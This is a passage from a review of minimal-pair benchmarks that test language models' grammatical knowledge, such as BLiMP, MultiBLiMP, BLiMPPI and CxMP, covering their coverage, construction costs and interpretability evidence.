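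The hand-written rules are a more serious problem for a single paradigm than for several paradigms that test the same point of grammar. For the filler-gap pairs without a gap, the rule was to choose the sentence without a question word. For the pairs with a gap, it was to choose the sentence with a question word. Each rule works almost perfectly on its own pairs and would fail on the others. A model can't use both rules unless it can distinguish the two kinds of pair, which differ in whether they contain a gap.

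Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, whose examples come from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, as an alternative to BLiMP. It has 519 types of sentence, with eight plausible handwritten examples of each, and people rated the sentences individually. The researchers formed 2,391 minimal pairs from these sentences and tested several models related to BERT. All the models were further below human accuracy than on BLiMP. A model that predicts each word from the previous two did about as well as BabyBERTa when scored with a correction for length and word frequency.

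Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also measured how much scores varied among the eight sentences of each type, which share a structure but use different words. Human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. They conclude that the models judge sentences differently from people, which is probably true, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The human figures are averages over many people, which removes much of the noise, and sentence probabilities inevitably change with the words. The simple word-count model, when scored by plain log-probability, came closest to people at 0.33, so low variation is not good evidence that a model knows grammar either.

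The dataset is smaller than BLiMP and has no labels for grammatical phenomena, so it can't show which parts of grammar a model handles badly. The models in the study were also small by current standards, and all the tests were in English.

There doesn't seem to be a direct published reply to the critique, but Li and Kim's work on models' internal states, which used LI-Adger as well as BLiMP, answers part of it. Their classifier used only the difference between the average internal states for acceptable and unacceptable sentences, yet when trained on one paradigm it often worked on another. A shortcut such as "choose the sentence without a question word" would seldom transfer like this. They also ran the classifier on the word just before a sentence became unacceptable, where there was nothing yet to detect, and its accuracy stayed within three points of a version trained on shuffled labels.

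This makes it less likely that the models rely only on a separate trick for each template, but it doesn't show that they use this information when they choose between sentences.

### Evidence from inside the models

If a model has one general rule for agreement, different kinds of agreement should depend on some of the same parts of the model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one of the numbers that make up a model's internal state. For each BLiMP paradigm, they found the 1% of units whose values differed most between good and bad sentences, and checked how many of these units pairs of paradigms shared.

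| Overlap with the units for agreement | Share of units |
|---|---|
| Other paradigms of the same kind (determiner-noun, subject-verb, anaphor) | 69%, 40%, 23% |
| Other kinds of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Sentences with a different noun or verb but no grammatical error | 13% |
| Phenomena other than agreement | 6% to 8% |
| Expected by chance | 1% |

Agreement stands out because in most other categories, paradigms that linguists group together shared only a few more units than unrelated ones did. The pattern was similar in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese.

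The third row weakens the conclusion. In this control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The overlap of 13% is only slightly below the lowest figure for different kinds of agreement and higher than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word, even if it is grammatical.

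Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether the units affect the models' choices. Setting a paradigm's units to zero lowered accuracy on that paradigm by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. The effect ranged from 21 points in Gemma to less than 1 in DeepSeek. But they did not disable only the shared units to see whether accuracy fell for every kind of agreement, and they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. The study shows that different kinds of agreement share units in these models, but it does not show that the models apply a single rule.

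Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested filler-gap dependencies more directly. They gave a model pairs of openings such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second still needs an object such as "her". They then copied one component's activity from one run of the model to the other and measured how much the prediction changed.

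In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same few components carried the information about the filler in all seven constructions tested, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". The results also held for words from a separate vocabulary. Strengthening these components improved accuracy on acceptability tests. Larger models showed a similar pattern. Negative polarity items had no such common mechanism across the eight environments tested, so a good average score on them may come from several narrower regularities.

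The shared mechanism developed faster for embedded questions than for sentences like "Who the dancer is listening to is you", which are about one-fifteenth as common in one English corpus. It was close to its final state for embedded questions after 4,000 training steps, but had still not reached that point for the rarer construction after 10,000.

Kumon and Yanaka's method compares the probabilities a model assigns after "who" and after "that", so a general preference for "that" can't hide the effect of the filler. Their results are consistent with models learning the link between a filler and its gap but still failing the BLiMP pairs that depend on it. To confirm this for the recent models that do badly on those pairs, researchers would need to run both tests on them.

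## Which grammatical phenomena are tested and which are left out

Researchers have tested language models, mostly in English, far more often on agreement than on phenomena that depend on meaning. BLiMP covers more of English grammar than earlier tests did, but it includes only contrasts that can be shown with two sentences of equal length. The choice of phenomena affects how good a model looks. GPT-2 matched people on BLiMP's agreement pairs but was about nine points behind them on the rest.

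### The studies before BLiMP

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested only subject-verb agreement. They collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and had LSTM networks predict, from the words before a present-tense verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. Examples were easy to find because any sentence with a present-tense verb supplies one. Linzen and colleagues knew that negative polarity items and reflexive pronouns also depend on sentence structure, but argued that success on agreement would strongly suggest that a model could master such structure.

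In one of their experiments, a network that saw only the nouns before the verb still got about 95% of the agreement examples right, because most sentences are simple. A model can therefore score very high on ordinary agreement examples while knowing little about sentence structure, which makes agreement a risky stand-in for the rest of grammar.

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) added reflexives and negative polarity items to the earlier tests of subject-verb agreement. It used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs, five times as many as BLiMP has, but they cover three phenomena instead of 12.

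In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) measured how much a question word such as "what" lowered a network's surprisal at a gap, and whether this effect shrank when the gap was inside an island. They found evidence that two LSTMs had learned three of the four kinds of island tested.

One of those networks appears to be the LSTM that later scored 46.6% on BLiMP's islands, below chance. Part of the reason is that BLiMP includes other kinds of island. Its three "left-branch" paradigms have pairs like "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and the LSTM averaged 33% on them. On the three kinds of island that it had seemed to have learned, it averaged 54%, which is still close to chance, so the choice of islands explains only some of the difference. The rest is probably because BLiMP compares two sentences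 instead of four.

Warstadt and colleagues list six earlier minimal-pair studies on subject-verb agreement, six on filler-gap dependencies and islands, five on NPIs, and three each on argument structure and on reflexives and binding. They list none on control and raising, ellipsis, quantifiers, determiner-noun agreement or irregular forms, which are five of BLiMP's 12 phenomena. They suspect that these gaps exist because building pairs is laborious.

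### BLiMP's selection of phenomena

Linguists have no agreed list of the core phenomena of English, so Warstadt and colleagues used syntax and semantics textbooks as an informal substitute. They assumed that linguists consider a phenomenon important if it often appears in these textbooks. They surveyed several textbooks and found nearly all of BLiMP's phenomena in at least one. They also report that BLiMP includes most of the topics that come up repeatedly in the textbooks and can be represented with minimal pairs.

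The first finding shows that BLiMP tests little that isn't in textbooks, but not how much textbook material it leaves out. The second concerns only topics that fit the format, and Warstadt and colleagues don't say how many didn't.

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compares the coverage of SyntaxGym, the other large English collection from 2020, with an introductory syntax textbook by Andrew Carnie. The textbook's chapter summaries contain 47 phenomena. SyntaxGym's 34 sets of tests cover 16 of them, about a third, though these come from 11 of the 15 chapters. The researchers adapted all but one of the 34 sets from published studies, so SyntaxGym mostly tests what earlier researchers had chosen to study.

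No such count seems to exist for BLiMP. BLiMP probably covers some topics that SyntaxGym lacks, such as control and raising, and misses others that SyntaxGym has. But the SyntaxGym result shows that a collection can draw on most chapters of a textbook and still leave out most of the book's contents.

Textbooks are also an imperfect guide to what matters in a language. A topic may fill a chapter because linguists disagree about how to explain it, even if speakers rarely use the construction. Islands are probably an example. BLiMP has eight paradigms for islands, more than for subject-verb agreement, which appears in almost every English text. This weighting is reasonable for testing a theory of grammar, but less so for estimating how well a model handles the English that people use.

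Coverage can also be narrow within a phenomenon. BLiMP's four paradigms on quantifiers test only two restrictions. One excludes phrases such as "at most" after a negative ("No boy knew at most six guys"), and the other excludes words like "all" and "every" after "there is" or "there are". Even agreement tests have relied on a small group of hand-chosen verbs, as *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) points out.

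*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* tested a wider range of verbs and found that models still made agreement errors on verbs to which they assigned low probability in the sentence. The verbs to which they assigned high probability were mostly in the correct form, so the same models scored lower or higher depending on which verbs the test included.

### What does not fit into a pair

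BLiMP omits some parts of grammar because its own rules exclude them, and others because no pair of sentences can show the contrast. The table gives examples of both, along with two problems from other collections.

| Left out | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Principle B of binding theory | Lori helped her. | Unacceptable only if "her" means Lori |
| Principle C of binding theory | She said that Lori won. | Unacceptable only if "she" means Lori |
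| Most ellipsis | Anna can swim, and Ben can too. | The version without ellipsis is longer |
| Non-existent forms | Aaron breaked the unicycle. | Some models have no such word in their vocabulary |
| NPIs in conditionals | If she ever drinks milk again, I will be surprised. | Removing "if" damages the whole sentence |
| Confusing but grammatical sentences | The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home. | The sentence breaks no rule |

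Roughly, under Principle B an ordinary pronoun cannot refer to someone named in its own clause, and under Principle C a name cannot refer back to a pronoun like the "she" in the table. Linguists mark the intended reading with subscript letters. Without them, the allowed and forbidden readings of "He loves John" have the same words, so there is no second sentence to compare. Principle A is easier to test because it governs reflexives, and "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is unacceptable on any reading.

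BLiMP's two ellipsis paradigms satisfy the length rule by moving an adjective. "Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several" becomes "Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big", which has the same number of words. This method doesn't work for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben.

The reason for leaving out "breaked" mostly no longer applies. The 5-gram model and the LSTM had fixed vocabularies and treated all words outside them as the same unknown word. Current models build words from smaller pieces, so they can give "breaked" a probability. A new benchmark could include such forms, which are interesting because children produce them.

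The last sentence in the table means that a child whom someone had kicked found her way home, but most readers first take "kicked" as the main verb. Hu and colleagues test such sentences by checking whether a model assigns "found" a higher probability when "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" cannot be a main verb there. Both versions are grammatical, so the test measures how a model processes a sentence rather than which sentence it accepts.

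### What researchers have studied most

Graichen and colleagues, whose pooled BLiMP scores appear above, also counted how often researchers study each phenomenon. They searched Google Scholar and followed the references of six earlier reviews, with a cut-off of July 31, 2025. From 636 candidates, they kept 337 articles that tested the grammar of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. These articles supplied 3,074 results. They recorded 32 kinds of information about each article. They used AI tools to help with four of these, including the phenomena tested, but checked every phenomenon label by hand.

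Most of the research concerned formal properties of sentences: how words group into phrases, agreement, parts of speech, hierarchical structure and word order. Binding, negation, negative polarity items, ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies received much less attention. About 62% of the articles studied only one category of phenomenon. English was included in 91% of the articles and was the only language in 69%.

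Only 42 articles used a benchmark that combines several phenomena. Of these, 29 used BLiMP, 11 used CoLA and three used SyntaxGym. Researchers who want a broad test of English grammar therefore usually choose BLiMP, and their tests leave out the phenomena it doesn't cover.

The review may exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Its search terms covered "syntactic" structure or knowledge, but some researchers class negative polarity items (NPIs) as semantics. Articles that do so would have been harder to find, although following references probably recovered some of them.

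The most studied phenomena are often, but not always, the easier ones. Outside the benchmarks, Graichen and colleagues estimate that accuracy is about 11 percentage points above average for agreement and about 9 below for both argument structure and the category of negation and NPIs. Accuracy is also about 6 points below average for hierarchical structure, even though researchers have studied it extensively. The estimate for agreement depends heavily on one multilingual study, which supplied 77% of the scores in that category.

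### Polarity items in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* fills part of the gap on negative polarity items (NPIs), with 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. In 21 of these languages, words like "nobody" normally need a separate negative. The Polish for "Nobody came" is literally "Nobody not came", and is unacceptable without the "not". The benchmark includes such words as polarity items, along with words like English "ever" and "yet".

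The sentences come mostly from treebanks, which are corpora annotated with the grammatical structure of each sentence. A script finds a polarity item and uses the annotation to locate the word or structure that licenses it. It then removes or replaces the licensor to produce the unacceptable sentence. In English, for example, it can turn a question into a statement:

> Have you sent this to congress yet?
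> \*You have sent this to congress yet.

In a Swedish pair, "few of them" becomes "some of them", which does not license "ever". Removing a negative often shortens the sentence, so the researchers compare perplexity, which adjusts for length. They could not cover conditionals or comparatives.

Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0% across the languages, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, reached 97.9%. The averages were lowest for Icelandic (77.7%), Norwegian Nynorsk (83.1%) and Slovak (84.3%). 5-gram models, each trained on one language, averaged 63.2%. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the pairs the 5-gram models got right and 87.7% on the rest. This gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest, so the larger models depended less on common word sequences.

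The English average was 98.5%, which is surprising given how hard BLiMP's NPI pairs are. White and Arase's seven recent models averaged about 76% on regenerated BLiMP pairs with common words, but two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, each scored 99.1% on the English *BLiMPPI* pairs. The *BLiMPPI* script removes the licensor, while some BLiMP pairs keep it but put it in the wrong place, as in "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". BERT also did worse on the licensor's position than on its presence. The low BLiMP scores therefore don't show that English NPIs are difficult for models in general. However, the models may have seen some of the treebank sentences during training, and the English set has only 212 pairs.

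Small models can also learn more about NPIs than the early BLiMP results suggested. The researchers tested seven models, each trained on one language with ten passes over a text equivalent to about 20 million English words. By the end of training, all seven scored well above chance on NPIs, whereas the LSTM in the BLiMP paper barely beat chance after training on 83 million tokens.

The quality of the pairs varies between languages. Speakers checked a sample of pairs in 17 languages, and in 9.6% of their judgments they found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. The rate was at most 7% in the languages that require a separate negative, but 20% in German and 30% in English, where many polarity items have other uses. These are not error rates for the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately included pairs on which models did very well or very badly. The researchers corrected or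 removed the faulty pairs and regenerated others.

### Constructions and their meanings

A model can prefer every acceptable sentence in BLiMP without understanding any of them. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tests understanding instead. Its benchmark draws on Construction Grammar, a theory in which the basic units of language are constructions, or patterns that pair a form with a meaning. It covers nine constructions, and each item has a sentence containing one of them, followed by a plausible or an implausible statement about what it means. The table gives an example of each construction, with names added.

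| Construction | Sentence | Follow-up (plausible/implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma/Lisa is more difficult than helping Lisa/Emma. |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma. | The one who becomes stronger is Lisa/Emma. |
| Way | Tom pushed his way into the room. | He did so while moving/staying. |
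| Conative | Lisa kicked at the ball. | Whether she succeeded in kicking the ball is unclear/clear. |
| Causative "with" | Tom covered Dan with a coat. | The one who provided the coat is Tom/Dan. |
| Ditransitive | Lisa bought Emma a gift. | The one who received the gift is Emma/Lisa. |
| Caused motion | Tom pulled Emma out of the water. | The one who got moved is Emma/Tom. |
| Resultative | Tom pushed Emma awake. | The one who became awake is Emma/Tom. |
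| Intransitive motion | Tom ran into Dan. | The one who moved is Tom/Dan. |

Both follow-ups are grammatical, so the model passes only if it assigns a higher probability to the first sentence with the plausible follow-up than with the implausible one. The same format could in principle test Principles B and C, since a follow-up can state who a pronoun refers to.

OpenAI's GPT-5 helped generate the roughly 43,000 pairs from templates. Oba and Sugawara had three native speakers judge each of 896 items, and the majority chose the intended answer 96.7% of the time. Many items also have a version with the two participants swapped, which catches a model that always picks the more likely name or role.

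Small models trained on about as many words as a child hears scored close to chance. In the Pythia family, which runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on most constructions started to rise at about 1.4 billion. Even Llama 3.1 70B had trouble with some constructions. GPT-5 got most of them right, but the researchers had to prompt it because its probabilities are not available, so its scores can't be compared directly with the other models' scores.

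Oba and Sugawara also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. On BLiMP, the models reached about 80% after roughly 50 billion tokens and then gained only one or two points. Their scores on constructions kept improving until the end of training. The researchers conclude that models learn grammatical form early and the meaning of constructions more gradually.

The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. Much stronger models also score about 80% on BLiMP when scored by probability, and many do better when researchers ask them about the sentences. The flat BLiMP curve may therefore reflect a limit of the scoring method, and the OLMo models may have kept learning grammar that this method could not detect.

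It is also unclear how much the models understood from the construction itself, since the words alone are often enough to find the answer. In "Tom pulled Emma out of the water", anyone who knows what "pull" means can work out who moved. Oba and Sugawara replaced the main words of four constructions with invented ones and tested Llama 3.1 70B again. Its scores fell sharply but stayed slightly above chance. In an earlier experiment, people could get some meaning from sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax", but they answered different questions from the model, so the comparison is rough.

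### When an overall score misleads

A benchmark's overall score depends on how many of its questions test phenomena on which models score well. In BLiMP, 16 of the 67 paradigms test agreement and only two test ellipsis. The next table splits the published results by phenomenon.

| | GPT-2 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agreement paradigms | 92.5% | 92.4% | +0.1 |
| Other 51 paradigms | 78.1% | 87.4% | −9.3 |
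| All 67 paradigms | 81.5% | 88.6% | −7.1 |

If agreement made up half of BLiMP, the same GPT-2 model would score only 4.6 points below people. On a benchmark that tested only agreement, it would appear to have human-level grammar.

*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a critical review of the field, notes that BLiMP's creators treated average accuracy across phenomena as a measure of linguistic knowledge. SyntaxGym's creators also used a combined score. Readers often cannot see how a model performed on each phenomenon, because more than half of the articles from which Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores report only the average.

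The same problem affects comparisons across languages. *BLiMPPI* compares six models' scores on polarity items with their scores on MultiBLiMP, which tests agreement, in the 28 languages that both cover. The models averaged 94.4% on agreement and 89.7% on polarity items. Gemma 3 27B did equally well on both, but OLMo 2 32B scored 11.3 points lower on polarity items than on agreement. Testing only agreement would therefore have made OLMo look much closer to Gemma than it was on polarity items.

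The consistent model rankings in the review are evidence on the other side. Graichen and colleagues measured consistency with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the models rank identically on two phenomena and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The average was about 0.58, which means that a random pair of models ranked in the same order on two phenomena about 79% of the time. Between argument structure and control/raising, tau was 0.82, with about 91% of pairs in the same order. Quantifiers were the exception, with only weak to moderate correlations.

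An overall score is therefore a reasonable way to choose the better of two models if the difference is large. It works less well for models with similar scores, because the review's figures come from models ranging from very small ones to RoBERTa-large, and such large differences in ability make rankings look more consistent. A consistent ranking also does not show how close any model is to people.

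The correlations also cover only phenomena in BLiMP, and the results on constructions suggest that they may not extend much further. The OLMo 2 models improved on constructions while their BLiMP scores hardly changed. Instruction tuning raised the Llama 3.1 models' scores on constructions such as the ditransitive but lowered them on "let alone" and the comparative correlative. BLiMP has no pairs that test Principles B and C, so it is unknown whether the models that do best on its reflexives would also do best on those principles.

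## What sentence pairs cost to build and how cheaper methods limit coverage

Warstadt and colleagues say the gaps in earlier tests are "likely due to" the work that minimal pairs require, but they don't measure that work. Researchers have since built collections in many other languages, often with methods that take less work, so we can now compare how much work each method takes and which parts of grammar it covers. The comparison only partly supports the conjecture.

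### What BLiMP cost

The easiest cost to calculate is that of the judges. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received $0.25 for every five judgments, so the 6,700 judgments cost

> 6,700 / 5 × $0.25 = $335

before Amazon's fees. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that five judgments took one to two minutes, which makes 22 to 45 hours of judging in total. Linguists did the rest of the work.

| Task | What it involved for BLiMP |
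|---|---|
| Choosing the contrasts | Surveying textbooks and finding contrasts that fit the format |
| Labelling the vocabulary | Recording the form, grammar and meaning of over 3,000 items |
| Writing and correcting templates | One for each of the 67 paradigms, plus two that failed the human check |
| Paying judges | 6,700 judgments |

The first three tasks probably take much more time than the fourth. If labelling each vocabulary item took only two minutes, for example, labelling the whole vocabulary would take 100 hours, more than twice as long as all the judging.

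The judging was cheap because people saw only 335 of the 67,000 pairs. Having 20 people judge every pair at the same pay rate would have cost $67,000.

QFrBLiMP, the test of Quebec French, took its judges much more time. Beauchemin and colleagues went through all 2,667 articles of the official language guide by hand and collected 25,153 example sentences. QFrCoLA has the same number of sentences from the same guide, so this work presumably served both datasets. They then arranged sentences into pairs, which a linguist sorted into 20 phenomena. Twelve students, paid the university's normal hourly rate, each judged all 1,761 pairs, which took up to 20 hours per student. That is up to 240 hours for about 21,000 judgments. As a result, every label in QFrBLiMP has human evidence, compared with one pair in 200 in BLiMP.

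### Pairs written by hand or taken from articles

The simplest method is for someone who knows the language well to write every pair. Linguists wrote LINDSEA's 380 Indonesian pairs on 38 contrasts and 200 Tamil pairs on 20, and native speakers checked them. JBLiMP avoided writing new pairs by taking 331 Japanese pairs, on 39 contrasts, from journal articles on syntax.

*Irish-BLiMP* (2025) describes its approach as labour-intensive. Three fluent speakers used grammar books to write 1,020 pairs covering 11 features of Irish, and at least two fluent speakers reviewed each pair. The labels follow the official standard, so they don't apply to dialect features.

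Hand-written sentence pairs can cover any contrast that a person can express in two sentences, and writing them requires no labelled vocabulary or software that analyses grammar. But hand-written sets are small, which *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins et al., 2025) attributes to the amount of work involved.

Scores on individual contrasts are imprecise when each contrast has few pairs. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on ten independent pairs has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 pairs. JBLiMP's 331 pairs give a fairly precise overall score, with a standard error of about 2 points, but eight or nine pairs per contrast can't reliably show which contrasts a model gets wrong most often. A collection can therefore cover a lot of grammar but be of limited use for comparing different areas of it.

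### Templates in other languages

Templates make it easy to produce many sentence pairs, because a script can fill each one as often as needed. They also make it tempting to reuse English material. According to Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, the Chinese benchmark CLiMP uses a translation of BLiMP's vocabulary, some added words for Chinese phenomena, and templates from a grammar book. It has 16,000 pairs but covers only 16 contrasts, and later researchers found that some of its sentences were unnatural or made no sense.

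ZhoBLiMP, a later Chinese benchmark, shows that templates can cover a wide range of grammar. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) describes how eight linguists collected contrasts from a syntax textbook, journal articles and the English BLiMP. They wrote grammar rules for the sentences, added the necessary words to a vocabulary and generated 300 pairs for each of more than 100 paradigms. It was difficult to find enough words with the right features, and words that go together naturally. Each new contrast adds to this work, while generating extra pairs for an existing contrast takes almost no effort.

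Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) kept the work small in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* by testing one phenomenon in each of three languages. In Basque, they tested whether the auxiliary verb agrees with the subject and objects. In Hindi, they tested whether the verb's form fits the presence or absence of a marker on the subject. In Swahili, which sorts its nouns into 18 classes, they tested whether a verb or adjective agrees with the class of its subject.

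For each language, the researchers labelled about 300 words by hand, a tenth as many as in BLiMP's vocabulary, and wrote scripts that generated 1,000 pairs for every sentence structure. Ten speakers of each language then judged five pairs per structure. Paying the 30 speakers whose answers counted $15.50 an hour for 20 minutes each cost about $155. Two of the eight Swahili structures failed BLiMP's standard for human agreement, which left 20 structures and 20,000 pairs across the three languages.

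Even a narrow test like this can reveal failures that English tests cannot. Across 18 versions of five multilingual models, average accuracy was 87% in Hindi and 74% in Basque, but only 50% in Swahili, no better than guessing. Agreement is one of the easiest parts of English for language models, but these models had mostly failed to learn it in Swahili sentences where another noun phrase came between the subject and the word that agrees with it. The models are old, so current ones may do better.

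### Edited sentences from corpora

Templates need a vocabulary with detailed labels. Researchers can avoid building one by taking sentences people have written and changing them to create an error. To do this on a large scale, they need the grammatical structure of each sentence, either from a treebank or from a parser, software that analyses sentences automatically.

*SLING* (2022) uses a Chinese treebank and templates to build 38,000 pairs covering 38 contrasts. The check by human judges cost about as much as BLiMP's. In the first round, eleven students each received $40 for judging 20 pairs from each of 30 paradigms, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. That round produced 6,600 judgments for $440. After a second round with five students, average human accuracy was 97%.

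*RuBLiMP* builds its pairs from automatically parsed Russian sentences taken from Wikipedia, news articles and books. Three researchers wrote rules that search for a particular structure and then add, replace, swap or move something in it, and a colleague reviewed each set of rules. The rules produced up to 350,000 candidates for a single contrast. After removing sentences that models had probably seen in training, the team kept 1,000 pairs for each of 45 contrasts. Twenty linguistics students, paid about $20 an hour on average, then checked a sample and found that 94% of the sampled pairs were plausible examples of the intended contrast.

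The sentences in *RuBLiMP* are far more varied than those in CLAMS, an earlier benchmark made by translating template sentences from English. CLAMS tests only subject-verb agreement, and its 40,000 Russian pairs use 126 different word forms in 70 sentence patterns. *RuBLiMP*'s 45,000 pairs contain about 86,500 word forms and 24,600 patterns.

*RuBLiMP* also tests parts of grammar that BLiMP omits, such as tense, verbal aspect, word formation and the case that a preposition requires. These suit the method because a rule can often create the error by changing the form of one word. Four of the 12 phenomena in *RuBLiMP* are kinds of agreement, and it does not cover islands, ellipsis or filler-gap dependencies. Island violations would be harder to produce this way, because the corpus would need enough suitable sentences and the parser would have to analyse long, complicated ones correctly.

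This approach is harder in languages with fewer resources because it depends on earlier work. To build the Urdu benchmark *UrBLiMP*, Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025) started with a treebank of 7,854 sentences. It had too few examples of the structures they wanted, so they searched 735 million tokens of ordinary text for patterns of words and cleaned the results by hand. They obtained 5,696 pairs on ten phenomena. Seventeen speakers then each judged about 190 pairs in roughly an hour and chose the intended sentence 96% of the time.

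Adeeba and colleagues report leaving out two constructions, including the one in "Children are hitting each other". They expect to be able to add them when Urdu has better parsers and larger annotated corpora. A person could write such pairs now, so the omission comes from their method of collecting sentences and their wish for many examples.

According to Suijkerbuijk and colleagues, the Scandinavian benchmarks NoCoLA (Norwegian) and DaLAJ (Swedish) use real mistakes from texts by second-language learners instead of constructed errors, and pair them with corrected versions. NoCoLA has over 99,000 such pairs. The errors are realistic, but these benchmarks can test only what learners get wrong in writing. If learners avoid complicated questions, for example, their texts won't contain island violations.

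### How MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the whole process. They used two large public resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of 296 treebanks in 168 languages, all annotated in the same way. UniMorph lists word forms with their grammatical features for 183 languages, recording for instance that "saw" can be the past tense of "see" or a singular noun. The pipeline has four stages:

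1. **Find candidates.** A script searches the treebanks for a noun that is the subject of a verb. It skips sentences marked as containing typing errors or foreign words, as well as subjects joined by a word like "and", whose number or gender may be unclear.
2. **Check that the language has the rule.** The script counts how often subjects and verbs actually agree.
3. **Create the error.** It looks up another form of the verb with a different number, person or gender, such as "walks" for "walk" in "The boys walk".
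4. **Balance the pairs.** It keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition, favouring less common subjects, verbs and distances between them.

The second stage matters because agreement can be optional. In Turkish, "The boys are walking" can have either a plural or a singular verb, and the singular is more common. A script that simply changed plural verbs to singular ones would mark a good sentence as bad and penalize models for preferring it. To prevent this, Jumelet and colleagues estimate probabilities such as

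> P(verb is plural | subject is plural and comes before the verb)

The next table gives their results for subjects that come before the verb.

| Subject | Verb | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Plural | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Plural | Singular | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Singular | Singular | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| Singular | Plural | 1.2% | 2.5% |

A condition counts as certain if the rate of agreement is significantly above 90%, and the script discards it if the rate is significantly below 90%. Dutch passes for both singular and plural subjects. Turkish passes only for singular subjects, so the benchmark has no Turkish pairs that rely on a plural subject taking a plural verb.

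The script also keeps conditions for which the evidence is unclear. In 14 of the 101 languages, no condition passed the test, so all their pairs come from these unclear conditions. Jumelet and colleagues checked samples in some of the languages, but say that reviewing all of them by hand would cost too much. At BLiMP's rate, 20 judgments on each of five pairs per language would cost about $500 in total, so the main difficulty may be recruitment. Finding 20 native speakers of each of the 101 languages would be far harder than paying them.

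The pipeline found about 1.4 million pairs, and balancing reduced them to 128,321. MultiBLiMP therefore has almost twice as many pairs as BLiMP and covers a hundred times as many languages, but all its pairs test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. Agreement in number between subject and verb yielded enough pairs in 90 languages, agreement in gender in 34, and agreement in person between subject and participle in only three. Languages without such agreement, like Chinese, cannot be included, and Indo-European languages are overrepresented.

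Testing many languages reveals differences that a second English agreement test would miss. On MultiBLiMP, Llama 3 70B got 99% of the English pairs right, which leaves almost nothing to measure in English. It averaged 98% on the languages most common on the web but 81% on the least common 60% of languages. However, MultiBLiMP doesn't show how the model handles questions or ellipsis in those languages.

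Jumelet and colleagues expect more complex phenomena to be difficult to add, because the pipeline creates errors by changing the form of a word. For example, "Who will Elizabeth cure and Gregory?" is ungrammatical even though none of its words is in the wrong form. Jumelet and colleagues plan a second version on word order, which would need a different way of creating errors.

The pipeline's low cost excludes the work of building the treebanks and word lists it depends on, which, as Jumelet and colleagues point out, took many annotators many years. The annotators built these resources for other purposes. MultiBLiMP could use them for free, but they determined what it could test.

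### Treebanks beyond agreement

*BLiMPPI*, the benchmark of polarity items in 33 languages, shows that treebanks can supply sentence pairs for more than agreement if researchers do more work for each language. Polarity items are too rare for one general procedure to work. The benchmark excludes almost all languages with fewer than 100,000 annotated words, and the test set for each remaining language was built separately.

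For many languages, the researchers took lists of polarity items from published linguistic research. For others, they used a script to search for pronouns, determiners and adverbs that occur mostly in environments such as negation, translated the candidates, and chose a cut-off for each language. They also adjusted the editing rules for particular languages. Native speakers or linguists helped build seven of the sets.

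Even so, the yield varied from 4,199 pairs in Russian to 13 in Hungarian and six in Indonesian. The software also failed to recognise many suitable contexts. It found one of the expected environments for 78% of the items in languages that require a separate negative with words like "nobody", but for only 56% in languages like English and German, partly because words such as "any" have other uses. A human reader could probably have classified many of the remaining sentences.

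### Pairs drafted by language models

Language models can also reduce the work of writing pairs. For the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues wrote ten pairs by hand for each of 84 contrasts, then gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as examples and had it write 90 more per contrast. They checked all 7,560 drafts by hand to make sure that each tested the right contrast and made sense, and corrected those that didn't. Because of these corrections, the final count of 90 per contrast doesn't show how many drafts were usable as the model wrote them.

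Radboud University's *BLiMP-NL* project ran for 17 months, from February 2023 to June 2024. That time included collecting acceptability ratings and reading times from people, so we can't infer how long the pairs alone took, but the whole project was evidently not quick even with model drafts.

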